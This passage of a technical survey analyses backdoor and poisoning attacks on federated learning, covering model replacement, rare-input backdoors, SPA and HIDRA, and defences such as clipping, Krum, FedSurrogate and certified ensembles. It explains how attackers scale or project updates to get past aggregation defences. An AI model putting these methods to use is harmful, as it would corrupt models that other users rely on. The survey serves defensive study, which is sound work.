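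Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that protects clients' privacy, lets the server see only the combined update. Krum and the median need the separate updates, so a developer who wants to use either rule with secure aggregation needs a different protocol.

### Results on images and next words

For the image task, Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 clients, and the server selected ten per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of vertically striped walls. Only the attacker had training images with these features.

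For the word task, the clients were 83,293 Reddit users, and the server selected 100 per round. One of the backdoors made the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The learning rate η was 800, so the scaling factor was again about 100.

In both tasks, one malicious client selected in a single round raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without reducing ordinary accuracy. An attacker who only poisoned the client's training data, without scaling the update, failed to insert the backdoor in one round. In another test, a single update inserted ten word backdoors at once. Each worked at least 90% of the time immediately afterwards, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than 1%.

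The 1,000 test images for each image backdoor were rotated and cropped versions of three photographs, so the test gives little evidence of how the model would treat other green cars.

Attackers who control more clients get more chances to replace the model. In the image task, attackers with 1% of the clients achieved the same backdoor accuracy as attackers with 20% who only poisoned their data. In the word task, eight clients out of about 80,000 were enough for a mean backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. The server would select one of these eight only about once in 100 rounds on average, so the backdoor must have lasted well beyond the round of the attack. The paper is inconsistent about how many clients data poisoning would need for the same effect, giving 400 in the introduction and 2.5%, or about 2,000, in the results.

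After a single attack, backdoor accuracy declined at a rate that depended on the backdoor. A backdoor that made the model complete "like driving" with "Jeep" was among the less durable, but it still worked for more than 20 rounds. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the model quickly lost backdoors inserted in the very early rounds, but those inserted after round 1,000 tended to last for a long time.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if backdoor accuracy is high for at least one round. This criterion suits a system that keeps sending updated models to users, but an operator who releases only the final model is at risk only if the backdoor lasts until release. At the pace of Google's older Japanese keyboard model, 20 rounds would take about six hours.

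### Krum and the median in the same paper

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested Krum in a single round of the word task with 1,000 clients. Krum returns one update unchanged, so the attacker doesn't need to scale its update. Every malicious client submitted the same backdoored model, which was close to the shared model. Krum was very likely to select the backdoored model even when the attacker controlled a tiny fraction of the clients.

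Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that clients' updates were almost perpendicular to one another. If honest updates have length r, the squared distance between two of them is then about 2r². A malicious update of length q in an unrelated direction has a squared distance of r² + q² from each honest update. Krum therefore selects the malicious update over the honest ones if it is shorter than they are, even if the attacker submits no identical copies of it.

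The same measurement suggests that Krum's original theorem didn't apply to this test. With 1,000 clients, the theorem requires the standard deviation of an honest update to be below about 2.2% of the gradient's length. Honest updates would then be almost parallel, with a typical cosine above 0.999. The data were also heterogeneous, which violates another premise. The test is therefore evidence against using Krum on such data, but not against the theorem.

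Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that, against MultiKrum, an attacker can combine scaling with the anomaly term, but they give no test results. They concede that the median protects against model replacement but object that it lowers accuracy. Without any attack, the word model reached 16.2% accuracy with median-based aggregation and 19.3% with averaging.

### One malicious client in ten

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, attacked Krum and the median with one malicious client out of ten. The clients trained on i.i.d. data from Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes and shoes. The attacker, who couldn't see the other clients' current updates, wanted the model to classify one particular sandal as a sneaker.

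Against Krum, the malicious client alternated between two steps. It trained on the sandal with the false label and doubled the resulting change, then trained on ordinary images while staying close to the honest clients' average update from the previous round. Krum selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds, and the model misclassified the sandal but performed well otherwise. When the client trained only on the false label, Krum selected its update in 34 of 40 rounds, but the model became useless for ordinary images.

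The median gave the opposite result. The alternating attack failed, but training only on the false label, with no scaling, made the model call the sandal a sneaker with about 90% confidence in 11 of 14 rounds, while ordinary accuracy remained good.

If the honest values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, one extreme value among ten shifts the median by about 0.14σ per parameter on average. Small shifts across many parameters were apparently enough to change how the model classified one image.

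This is a modest backdoor, since a classifier with 91% accuracy gets about 900 of the 10,000 test images wrong anyway. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also object that the attacker has to take part in every round to maintain it. However, when Bhagoji and colleagues tested averaging with a server that selected ten of 100 clients at random, the backdoor was still present at the end of training.

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, provide stronger evidence. Their attacker knows the aggregation rule and sees all honest updates before sending its own, much like the Byzantine clients in the theorems. Against Krum, the attacker searches the line between the honest average and the ideal malicious update for the most harmful point that Krum still selects. The table shows how many malicious clients out of 20 the attacker needed in tests on CIFAR-10:

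| Server's defence | Malicious clients | Backdoor success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 1 | 99.6% | 83.0% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | 78.9% |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.8% | 83.5% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90.5% | 87.9% |

The median of means, which also has a robustness proof, divides the clients into random groups, averages each group's updates and takes the median of the averages for each parameter. It withstood one malicious client but not two. Norm clipping limits the length of each update.

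### Why convergence doesn't exclude a backdoor

The attack on the median by Bhagoji and colleagues succeeded without violating the robustness bound proved by Allouah and colleagues, which requires only an honest majority and so held in every round. With one malicious client in ten, the bound allows the median's squared distance from the honest average to be about five times the variance of the honest updates. The calculated shift of 0.14σ per parameter corresponds to a squared distance of only 0.02 times that variance.

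Convergence results don't rule out a backdoor, because they describe the loss on the honest clients' data. Suppose a model computes p·u + q·v, where u is an ordinary feature of the input and v is 0 in every honest example. The honest loss doesn't depend on q, so two models with the same p, one with q = 0 and the other with q = 100, have the same loss and gradient. A theorem that training reaches a small gradient therefore applies equally to both, but their outputs differ by 100 on an input with v = 1. Honest clients also never correct q, because their gradient for it is always zero.

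In this example, the median would keep the attacker from changing q, since most clients send 0 for it. Krum might not, because it uses one client's whole update. In a neural network, most parameters affect many different inputs, so honest clients' updates vary, and an attacker can use that variation to shift even the median somewhat.

The word-prediction model is close to the simple example because about 94% of its parameters represent individual words, and each client changes only those for words in its own text. Bagdasaryan and colleagues use this to explain why backdoors with rare trigger sentences persist.

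Even if the honest data included a few correctly labelled copies of the attacker's inputs, the backdoor would barely raise the average loss on that data. If one honest example in 10,000 is such an input, and the backdoor raises the loss on it by 5, the average loss rises by 0.0005.

Yin and colleagues' bound on the distance between the trained parameters and the best ones comes closest to ruling out a backdoor. In a linear model, if that distance is at most Δ, the output on any input z, including one the attacker chose, differs from the best model's output by at most ‖z‖ · Δ. But the bound doesn't cover neural networks, and even for a simpler model, a developer would have to show that Δ is too small to change a classification.

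Even if training converges, the other convergence results give no reason to conclude that the model has no backdoor. Baruch and colleagues' backdoor attack, which hides in the variance among honest clients' updates, exploits the same gap. A developer who claims that a model has no backdoor needs separate evidence about its behaviour on inputs that honest clients rarely or never hold.

### Clipping updates and adding noise

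Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, replied that a simple defence stopped the backdoors they tried. The server clips each update, shortening any update longer than B to length B without changing its direction. It then averages the updates and can add a little random noise to each parameter.

If the server clips each client's update to length B before averaging the updates of n clients, one client can move the average by at most B/n per round, compared with sending zeros. For example, with 30 clients, a malicious client would have to send an update of length 30 to move the model by 1 in a single round. If B = 3, clipping cuts that update to length 3, so the model moves by only 0.1. If f malicious clients cooperate, they can move the average by at most f·B/n. This limit holds however much the honest clients' updates vary, and even if most clients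 are malicious.

Sun and colleagues used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, treating each person as a client. The server selected 30 clients per round, and the attacker wanted the model to read 7s written by 30 particular people as 1s. One malicious client took part in every round and knew the clipping bound B. Clipping updates to a length of 3 stopped the backdoor. It caused almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, because in most rounds at least 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. Clipping to 5 didn't stop the backdoor by itself, but adding noise after clipping weakened it.

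These results depend on how strongly honest training works against the backdoor. Let c measure how far the model has moved towards the backdoor, and suppose honest clients undo a share ρ of that movement each round. If one malicious client pushes as hard as clipping allows,

c(t+1) = (1 − ρ) · c(t) + B/n

and c levels off at B/(nρ). With B/n = 0.1, it stops at 1 if ρ is 10% and at 10 if ρ is 1%. Sun and colleagues allowed honest clients to hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted 7s, which should make ρ larger. The same clipping may fail against a backdoor that honest data hardly affect, and Avent and colleagues report that later backdoors on rare inputs did get past clipping and noise.

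Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their attack may not be the strongest possible within the clipping limit, particularly if the attacker plans over several rounds. All four also contributed to the survey by Avent and colleagues, which calls the result a "preliminary success". The survey also says that nobody knows how to choose the clipping limit and the noise for a given model and share of malicious clients.

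The same defence worked less well for Bagdasaryan and colleagues on the word task. With 1,000 clients in a round, 50 of them malicious, and a clipping limit of B = 15, the attacker could move the average by up to 50 × 15/1,000 = 0.75. In a separate test, their backdoored models were about 0.3 to 1.1 from the shared model before scaling, so a limit of 0.75 would stop some backdoors but not others. The attack worked for some sentences, but five of the ten needed updates longer than 15. Stricter clipping and more noise stopped the attack but greatly reduced ordinary accuracy.

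Later results also vary by task. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that clipping and noise reduced backdoor accuracy to 16% in one setting without much effect on ordinary accuracy. On Reddit comments, clipping alone left backdoor accuracy at 60% to 70%, and adding noise lowered it only slightly. In *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022), the attacker changed only the parameters for rare words. Clipping that preserved ordinary accuracy hardly reduced the backdoor's final success.

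Fenaux and colleagues tested an attacker who scaled each malicious update to the clipping limit. They found that one malicious client out of 20 was enough to plant a backdoor at any limit that left the model useful. They propose combining a rule such as Krum, which is meant to exclude large deviations, with retraining on a small set of clean images to remove what gets through. The best versions withstood every attack they tried, but the server needs its own clean data, and so far the evidence comes from attacks the defence's designers chose.

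## Backdoors on rare inputs

In the experiments where Sun and colleagues stopped a backdoor by clipping updates, honest clients held correctly labelled copies of the targeted images, so their training worked against the backdoor. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) removed most of that resistance by choosing inputs that honest clients rarely or never hold.

They call such inputs edge cases. A set of labelled examples is a p-edge-case set if

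P(x) ≤ p

for every input x in the set, where P is the distribution that the training data come from and p is small but greater than zero. They exclude p = 0 because inputs that could never occur are easier to detect. The labels can be anything the attacker likes. In one example, the attacker wants the model to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The photographs are genuine and a person would recognise the planes at once, but the training set contains none in those colours.

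Rarity matters because a backdoor grows larger when honest clients undo less of it each round, as the earlier calculation for clipping showed. Wang and colleagues confirmed the effect by giving honest clients some of the rare examples, correctly labelled. In all five of their tasks, the attack did worse as honest clients held more of these examples. It was still fairly strong when they held half.

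### Poisoned data and projected updates

The attack comes in three variants, which require increasing control over the client:

1. **Poisoned data only (black-box).** The malicious client runs the normal training program on a mixture of ordinary examples and mislabelled edge cases. For handwritten digits, the mixture was 100 ordinary images and 66 images of 7s from old Swedish church records, labelled as 1s.
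2. **Projected updates.** The client trains on the same kind of mixture but limits how far its model can move. Whenever the model is further than δ from the shared model, the client pulls it back to that distance. If the server clips or rejects updates longer than some limit, the attacker sets δ just within it.
3. **Projection with model replacement.** The client also scales up its update to cancel the other clients' contributions, as in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack. It uses a smaller δ in training, so that the update stays within the limit after scaling.

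The backdoor is weak if the mixture contains too few edge cases. Using only edge cases also weakened the backdoor in the plane task and made the client's update conspicuously long in the digit task.

An attacker who isn't sure which inputs are rare can estimate how rare each one is. Wang and colleagues feed ordinary examples through a trained network, record the outputs of its second-to-last layer, and fit a probability distribution to them. Candidate inputs with a low estimated probability are suitable edge cases.

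### The tests

| Task | Clients | Clients per round | Rare input | Attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 200 | 10 | Southwest Airlines planes | truck |
| Handwritten digits (EMNIST) | 3,383 | 30 | Swedish 7s | 1 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 10 | people in traditional Cretan costume | an unrelated class |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1,948 | 10 | praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | negative |
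| Next word (Reddit) | 80,000 | 100 (10 in the appendix) | sentences about Athens | a negative word |

All the tests started from models that already worked reasonably well, such as a CIFAR-10 classifier with 77.7% accuracy. In the main comparison of defences, each round had ten clients and one malicious client took part in every tenth round, so the attacker sent one update in a hundred. Wang and colleagues also tried attackers who controlled 0.5% to 5% of all clients and took part only when the server happened to select them. Smaller shares slowed the attack, but it still planted the backdoor if training ran long enough.

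They plot backdoor and ordinary accuracy as curves and don't list final values. For CIFAR-10 and the tweets, their conclusions are:

| Defence | Poisoned data only | Projected updates |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | failed | succeeded |
| MultiKrum | failed on CIFAR-10, succeeded on tweets | succeeded |
| Geometric median | succeeded on both | succeeded |
| Norm clipping | succeeded on both | succeeded |

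The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Projected updates also got past a defence that added a little noise to the shared model. In a separate test of the poisoned-data attack, noise did keep the backdoor out, but it reduced ordinary accuracy.

Poisoned data alone fails against Krum because training on unusual examples produces a long update, far from the others. Projection keeps the malicious update short enough and close enough to the others that Krum can select it. When it does, Krum makes the attack stronger, because no honest updates dilute the malicious one.

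These successes took some tuning. On CIFAR-10, the attack with a limit of δ = 2 got past clipping but failed against Krum, MultiKrum and the geometric median. Wang and colleagues then tried smaller limits, each of which shrank further during training, until the attack worked. A real attacker may not have a copy of the server's defence to test limits against.

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences. Averaged over the defences, the edge-case backdoor succeeded on 59.7% of the attacker's inputs on MNIST and 40.5% on CIFAR-10, while an ordinary backdoor with an artificial trigger succeeded on 73.3% and 74.2%. Backdoors on rare inputs are hard for honest clients to correct, but they aren't the most successful attacks on average.

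A success rate on rare inputs also needs a baseline, because some of the errors may be ordinary mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe edge cases as inputs that a model would normally classify correctly. But in one of their tests, a model that had never been trained on pictures of another airline's planes classified them poorly even without a successful backdoor. A developer can measure the ordinary error rate by testing a model trained without the attacker.

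### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a finished model misclassifies it. Wang and colleagues prove a link between such examples and backdoors. Their theorem has three premises:

1. The model is a fully connected network with ReLU activations (units that output zero for negative inputs), and no layer's weight matrix has a norm above 1.
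2. At some layer, the activations of all the examples, ordinary and rare, are linearly independent. No example's activations are a weighted sum of the others'.
3. For every rare input, a change shorter than ε would make the model output the attacker's label.

Then there is a backdoored model that differs from the original only in that layer's weights. It treats all the ordinary examples exactly as before and gives the attacker's label on all the rare ones. If W and W′ are the layer's weights before and after, and m is the number of rare inputs, the change can be as small as

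‖W − W′‖ ≤ ε · √m / ρ

where ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of activations. It is close to zero if some example's activations are nearly a weighted sum of the others'.

Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, which is a major unsolved problem. But the second premise is very restrictive. In a layer that receives 512 values, at most 512 examples can have linearly independent activations, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Where the premise does hold, a backdoor exists even without the third premise, because the attacker can choose the layer's output for every example separately and give each rare input the output of an ordinary truck. The adversarial examples affect only the size of the change, and the theorem allows that change to be enormous if ρ is small.

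The theorem also gives a lower bound on the weight change, which explains why the attack uses rare inputs. Suppose the attacker needs the outputs for a rare input and an ordinary one to move apart by 1. If the two inputs are 0.01 apart at some layer, the weights must change by at least 100. If they are 10 apart, the minimum is 0.1.

Neither bound involves the aggregation rule. The theorem shows that a backdoored set of weights exists, but an attacker still has to get the server to adopt it. The experiments provide the evidence that this is possible.

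### Is a backdoor hard to find?

Two further results concern a defender who has the finished model f and a function g that gives the correct output for every input. The first is that deciding whether f equals g on all inputs between 0 and 1 is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle (3-SAT) into a network that differs from g exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

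This result covers only the worst case, so a defender might still detect most of the backdoors that attackers actually plant. Its definition of a backdoor also includes any difference between f and g. Every real classifier makes mistakes, so a defender would want to know whether someone planted a particular mistake, which is a different problem.

The second result is that, if inputs are spread evenly over that range, one can construct f and g that differ only in a region of exponentially small volume. A gradient-based search will almost certainly miss this region, because the gradients are zero nearly everywhere. The proof sketch mistakenly uses the region where the average input value is at least 1/2, which is half of the total volume. A threshold of 3/4 would fix this, because the region's share of the volume would then be at most e^(−n/8) for n input values, or about 10⁻¹⁶⁷ for a CIFAR-10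 image, which has 3,072 values.

However, nobody would come across an input that rare by chance, so a backdoor in such a region is only dangerous if the attacker can supply the input. The result doesn't cover much more common inputs, such as the planes, the Swedish 7s and the tweets. Backdoors on those could harm real users, but a defender also has a chance of collecting similar examples and testing them.

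### The cost to honest clients with unusual data

A rule that rejects updates for being unusual will also reject honest clients whose data are unusual. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving correctly labeled images of Southwest planes to ten of the 200 honest CIFAR-10 clients. Krum never selected an update from these ten, whereas random selection would have picked one in about one round in twenty. MultiKrum selected them occasionally, but only when several took part in the same round.

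In a second test, 90 clients held i.i.d. data and took part in every round. One honest client also had 588 correctly labelled pictures of WOW Airlines planes, while an attacker tried to plant the Southwest backdoor with poisoned data. Krum kept the backdoor out but also rejected the honest client, and the model did poorly on the WOW planes. Without a defence, the model did better on the WOW planes but also learned the backdoor.

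Wang and colleagues measured fairness as the lowest accuracy on any client's data divided by the highest. Each client had about 556 ordinary images. If the model misclassified every WOW plane and did equally well on everyone's ordinary images, the ratio would be about 0.49, meaning the model would be about half as accurate for the client with the WOW planes as for the others.

But the extra pictures doubled the data this client held. Wang and colleagues report that clients with more data send longer updates, which Krum tends to reject regardless of what the data contain, so the test doesn't separate the effect of unusual data from the effect of more data. Krum also uses only one of 90 updates in each round, so even a typical client contributes very little.

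More recent figures show the same drawback in newer defences. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) reports how many honest clients each defence rejected. In the tests below, 4 of 20 clients were malicious, the data were heterogeneous, and the backdoor made a CIFAR-10 classifier label any image containing a small red square as "automobile".

| Defence | Honest clients rejected | Backdoor success | Ordinary accuracy |
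|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | – | 99.8% | 90.3% |
| FLAME | 31.9% | 1.9% | 83.2% |
| FedGrad | 71.5% | 0.9% | 80.9% |
| Snowball | 87.6% | 5.0% | 69.9% |
| FedSurrogate | 9.1% | 1.6% | 87.9% |

Snowball rejected about 14 of the 16 honest clients and was 20 points less accurate than the plain average. With i.i.d. data, it reached 89.2% accuracy, about three points below the plain average. Rejecting honest clients probably reduces accuracy slightly when the remaining clients hold the same kind of data, and much more when they don't. A developer who reports only average accuracy could miss this, because a small group with unusual data hardly affects that figure.

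### FedSurrogate and SPA

FedSurrogate, the defence that Abacha and colleagues propose, tries to reject fewer honest clients. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It finds the five layers in which the clients' updates differ most in direction and groups the clients by their updates to those layers. It provisionally trusts the largest group.
2. It scores every client by how its parameters line up with the average update, and averages the scores over past rounds. It uses them to expel some trusted clients and readmit some suspects.
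3. For clients it still considers malicious, it replaces those five layers with the layers of the most similar trusted client. It then includes the result in the average at a weight of 0.3.

In the main tests, on four image datasets and with three kinds of backdoor, no attack succeeded on more than 2.1% of inputs. Ordinary accuracy stayed within about three percentage points of its level under plain averaging. Three attacks designed to get around defences of this kind, two of them by Abacha and colleagues themselves, succeeded on at most 2.5% of inputs. One of the three raised the share of honest clients rejected to 16.4%, although Abacha and colleagues claim in their abstract that this rate is below 10% for all attacks.

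FedSurrogate assumes an honest majority, but in the tests that wasn't enough to prevent backdoors. Backdoor success was below 1.6% with up to 35% malicious clients, then rose to 15.3% at 40% and 74.9% at 45%. The description of the second step is also contradictory. It says that honest clients have high scores, but also that the step removes the clients with the highest scores. A developer would have to check the published code to find out what was tested. All the triggers were artificial patterns, so the results provide little evidence about rare natural inputs.

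Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SPA*, present an attack that targets the assumption behind many such defences, that training a backdoor makes an update look different. Instead of training the model on false labels, SPA works in two steps:

1. The attacker searches for a faint pattern that pushes the current shared model towards the target class when added to an image.
2. The malicious client trains its model so that images with this pattern produce the same internal features as real images of the target class. Clean images have to keep the features they had in the shared model.

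The attacker controlled one client out of 100, and the server drew ten per round. The attack was limited to 100 rounds late in training, so the malicious client took part only about ten times. On CIFAR-10, the results were as follows:

| Defence | Success, ordinary backdoor | Success, SPA | Ordinary accuracy, SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 67.0% | 99.9% | 92.6% |
| MultiKrum | 0.4% | 100.0% | 92.4% |
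| FLAME | 0.3% | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 3.5% | 98.3% | 91.1% |

Zhu and colleagues tested SPA against six defences on three datasets, and it succeeded on more than 98% of inputs in every case. In a longer test with three malicious clients and no defence, the success rate was still above 90% more than 900 rounds after the attack ended. The main attack used at most one malicious client in ten, so it met the assumptions of Bareilles and colleagues' bound for MultiKrum.

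Some of this success may not come from poisoning. The attacker chooses a trigger that already misleads the shared model, so the trigger is partly an adversarial example. With a fixed trigger instead of an optimised one, success fell from 99.9% to 68.1%, which suggests that the poisoned training plants a backdoor but that the choice of trigger contributes a lot. Separating the two effects would require testing the optimised trigger on a model trained without the attacker. If the trigger also misled that model, no aggregation rule could prevent that.

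Neither paper tests SPA against FedSurrogate, and FLAME's results suggest that this gap matters. FLAME held every attack in Abacha and colleagues' main tests to a success rate of about 2%, but SPA succeeded against it almost every time. Stopping older attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defense will stop a new one.

### Defences with a certificate

FedSurrogate has no theorem about backdoors, unlike a certified defence, which guarantees that a bounded attacker can't have changed the model's answer on a particular input. That guarantee is much closer to the security claim than a bound on the distance between updates is.

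Zhang and colleagues describe CRFL as the first certifiably robust federated learning method against backdoors. During training, the server clips the shared model's parameters and adds noise to them. To classify an input, CRFL makes many noisy copies of the finished model and takes a vote among their predictions. The certificate combines the vote result with a calculation of how close the poisoned and clean models stay during training.

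The voting step alone shows why the certificate tends to cover only small attackers. Suppose the noise in each parameter is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and one label wins 99% of the votes. That label is then guaranteed to keep its majority if the parameters shift by less than about 2.33σ. With σ = 0.005, one of the noise levels that Wang and colleagues used, the certified shift is about 0.012. Under their clipping limit of 2, one malicious client in ten can move the average by 0.2 in a single round, about 17 times as far. CRFL's full certificate also counts the noise from training, so its limit is different, but more noise still covers a larger attacker and makes the model less accurate.

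In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark on MNIST, backdoors and other data poisoning attacks had an average success rate of 76.0% under CRFL and 76.7% under plain averaging. This result is consistent with CRFL's certificate, which covers only attackers within its bound. A developer who relies on the certificate therefore needs to show that the expected attacker is within that bound.

*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, by Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), states its guarantee in terms of the number of malicious clients, not how far they move the model. The server trains many separate models, each on a small random group of clients, and takes a majority vote of the models' predictions. A malicious client can affect only the models whose groups include it.

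Suppose there are 1,000 clients and each model learns from ten of them. If 20 clients are malicious, about 18% of the models include at least one. In the worst case, all of these models switch their votes from the leading label to the runner-up, so the result is safe if the lead is more than 37 percentage points. With 67 malicious clients, more than half of the models are affected, and even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee. Smaller groups would raise this limit, but each model would learn from fewer clients. If few enough clients are malicious, the certificate holds whatever they send, including a backdoor like SPA's.

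Both certificates depend on a clear vote, which is a problem for rare inputs. If few honest clients have pictures of Southwest planes, most models in the ensemble will never have trained on one, and their votes may well be split. The server would then have no certificate for the inputs this attack targets. Even a clear vote only guarantees that the attacker didn't change the answer, which could still be wrong if most of the models never trained on such a plane.

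## An attack on the rules with the strongest bounds

Many attacks on Krum, the median and the trimmed mean rely on small deviations that add up over many parameters. Statisticians have developed aggregation rules that test for this pattern and have a proven error limit that doesn't grow with the number of parameters. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) presents HIDRA, an attack on these rules that exploits a shortcut developers took to run them on neural networks.

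### Weak and strong bounds

In this section, ε is the attacker fraction in a round, and λ is the largest variance of the honest updates in any direction. A direction can be a single parameter or a combination of parameters, such as their sum. The bias is the distance between a rule's output and the honest average. Choudhary and colleagues call a bound weak if it allows a bias of order

√(εd) · √λ

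and strong if it allows only about

√ε · √λ

The median and the trimmed mean have weak bounds because an attacker who controls a fraction ε of the clients can shift each of the model's d parameters by about √ε standard deviations, and these shifts combine to √(εd). With 20% malicious clients and a million parameters, √ε is about 0.45 and √(εd) is about 447.

A strong bound is possible because malicious updates must push in the same direction to move the average. If they make up a fraction ε of all updates, shifting the average by b requires them to lie b/ε away on average in that direction, which adds about b²/ε to the variance there. If the server ensures that no direction has a variance much above λ, b can't be much larger than √(ελ).

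The small coordinated shifts used by Baruch and colleagues show the difference. In a model with a million parameters, shifting each one by one standard deviation σ puts the malicious updates 1,000σ from the honest average, all in the same direction. With 20% malicious clients, the variance in that direction rises from about σ² to about 160,000σ².

A rule called Filtering uses this as follows:

1. The server finds the direction in which the updates vary most.
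2. If the variance in that direction is below a threshold, the server returns the average of the updates.
3. Otherwise, it removes updates that lie far out in that direction, or gives them less weight, and starts again.

A related rule, No-Regret, uses the same loop with a different formula for the weights. The threshold must be somewhat above λ, or the server would discard honest updates. Published thresholds range from about 4.5 to 9 times λ, so the server needs an estimate of λ.

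The repetition is essential, as Choudhary and colleagues show with an attack on DnC, a defence by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr that looks for the direction of greatest variance only once. They placed one malicious update very far out in one direction and the other malicious updates 50 times closer in a perpendicular direction. DnC removed only the first, so the others could shift the average as far as the attacker liked.

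### Splitting updates into chunks

The standard way to find the direction of greatest variance takes a number of steps proportional to d³, where d is the number of parameters. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that it takes 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters. For a million parameters, 100 times as many, it would take a million times as long, or almost five years, and the server may have to repeat the calculation dozens of times per round.

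Developers therefore split each update into chunks of, say, 1,000 parameters, ran Filtering on each chunk separately and joined the results. A chunk takes about 0.15 seconds, so a thousand take about 150 seconds. But the theorem covers Filtering on whole updates. With chunks, the strong bound applies only within each chunk, and an attacker can bias all the chunks at once.

In each chunk, HIDRA places all the malicious updates at the same point, at a distance D from the honest average and in the direction opposite to it. This moves the average by εD and raises the variance in that direction to at most

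(1 − ε) · λ + ε(1 − ε) · D²

where λ now refers to the chunk. The attacker chooses D so that the variance just reaches the threshold. For ε = 0.2 and a threshold of 4.47λ, D is 4.8√λ and the bias is 0.96√λ. (Choudhary and colleagues use a slightly more cautious formula, which gives 0.91√λ.) The server then removes nothing and returns the plain average, malicious updates included. If the bias is larger than the honest average in that chunk, the result points backwards.

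Biases in separate chunks are perpendicular, so their squares add up. A bias of b in each of K chunks gives a total of

√(K · b²) = b · √K

A model with a million parameters has 1,000 chunks of 1,000, so the total bias is about 32b.

### The experiments

Choudhary and colleagues trained image classifiers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and i.i.d. data. The models had 320,000 to 1.7 million parameters. The measured bias grew with the square root of the number of parameters and matched the prediction almost exactly, which confirms that Filtering and No-Regret let the malicious updates through.

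Under Filtering, accuracy fell from 94% to 7% on MNIST, by 70 points on Fashion-MNIST and by 62 points on CIFAR-10. No-Regret gave similar results on the first two datasets and was too slow to test on CIFAR-10. In several of these settings, accuracy fell from over 80% to below 10%, whereas earlier attacks reduced it by less than 5%. When the attacker saw only the malicious clients' own data, accuracy under Filtering fell by 86 points on MNIST, 65 on Fashion-MNIST and 26 on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell by 74 points when only 5% of clients were malicious.

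In a summary published with the paper, a reviewer notes that the experiments cover only one type of network. HIDRA's malicious updates are all identical, which makes the attack easy to spot, and Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that a specialised defence could detect it.

### How much of the damage comes from chunking

The factor of 32 is the ratio of the total bias to the bias in one chunk. It would also measure what the server loses by chunking if λ were the same for a whole update as for a chunk, but with 100 clients the two values differ.

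Suppose 80 honest clients send updates in which each of a million parameters has a variance of 1. The updates can differ in at most 79 independent directions, and the total variance is about a million, so at least one direction must have a variance of about 12,500 or more. In a chunk of 1,000 parameters, the largest variance in any direction is only about 20 if the noise is independent and normally distributed. If thresholds are set in proportion to these variances, the chunked version allows only about 1.3 times as much bias as Filtering on whole updates.

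The theorem for a federated version of Filtering in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* also permits a variance that grows with the number of parameters, d, even if the server never splits an update. Its threshold is proportional to d + k, where k is a little over 40 when 20 of 100 clients are malicious.

Some of the damage in the experiments may have come from the threshold instead. The server used one threshold for every chunk, based on the chunk with the highest variance, so the attacker could distort the other chunks more without exceeding it. Choudhary and colleagues didn't test Filtering on whole updates, so their results don't separate the two causes.

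Whatever the size of the loss, the theorem covered a different algorithm from the one the server ran. The same was true of MultiKrum until 2026. A developer relying on the chunked version would have needed a separate bound for it, with the threshold the server used.

### Is the bottleneck fundamental?

Choudhary and colleagues argue that any rule with a strong bound will have the same computational problem. They start by constructing a set of updates in which the honest ones are random noise. The malicious ones have the same length as the honest ones, but half lie along one direction and half along a perpendicular one. The direction of greatest variance is then approximately the difference between those two directions.

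Given a strong rule's output for this set, someone can find that direction with little extra work:

1. Subtract the rule's output from the plain average. The result points towards the malicious updates.
2. Pick out the updates that lie furthest in that direction.
3. Find two of them that are perpendicular, scale both to length 1 and take the difference.

A fast strong rule would therefore also give a fast way to find the direction of greatest variance in such sets, and Choudhary and colleagues know of no fast way to do that.

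This doesn't prove that a fast rule is impossible, and the direction of largest variance is easy to find in the constructed sets. Their formulas make the second-largest variance 1 − ε times the largest, or 80% of it for ε = 0.2. Power iteration, a standard method that repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the data, therefore shrinks the part of the vector outside that direction by a fifth on each pass. Fifty passes shrink it by a factor of about 70,000, and each pass takes time proportional to nd.

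The server can also avoid taking d³ steps when there are far fewer clients than parameters. It can find the direction from a table of inner products between updates, which takes about n²d steps for n clients and d parameters. For 100 clients and a million parameters, that is 10¹⁰ steps instead of 10¹⁸, which reduces the time from years to seconds. Choudhary and colleagues mention approximate methods that take about n²d steps in their footnotes, so chunking should have been unnecessary in their tests.

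The paper also discusses two earlier algorithms whose running time is nearly proportional to nd, but it describes both as impractical. One requires a solver that, according to the paper, doesn't exist for large models, and the other requires the number of directions the attacker uses as an input.

### Faster rules without chunks

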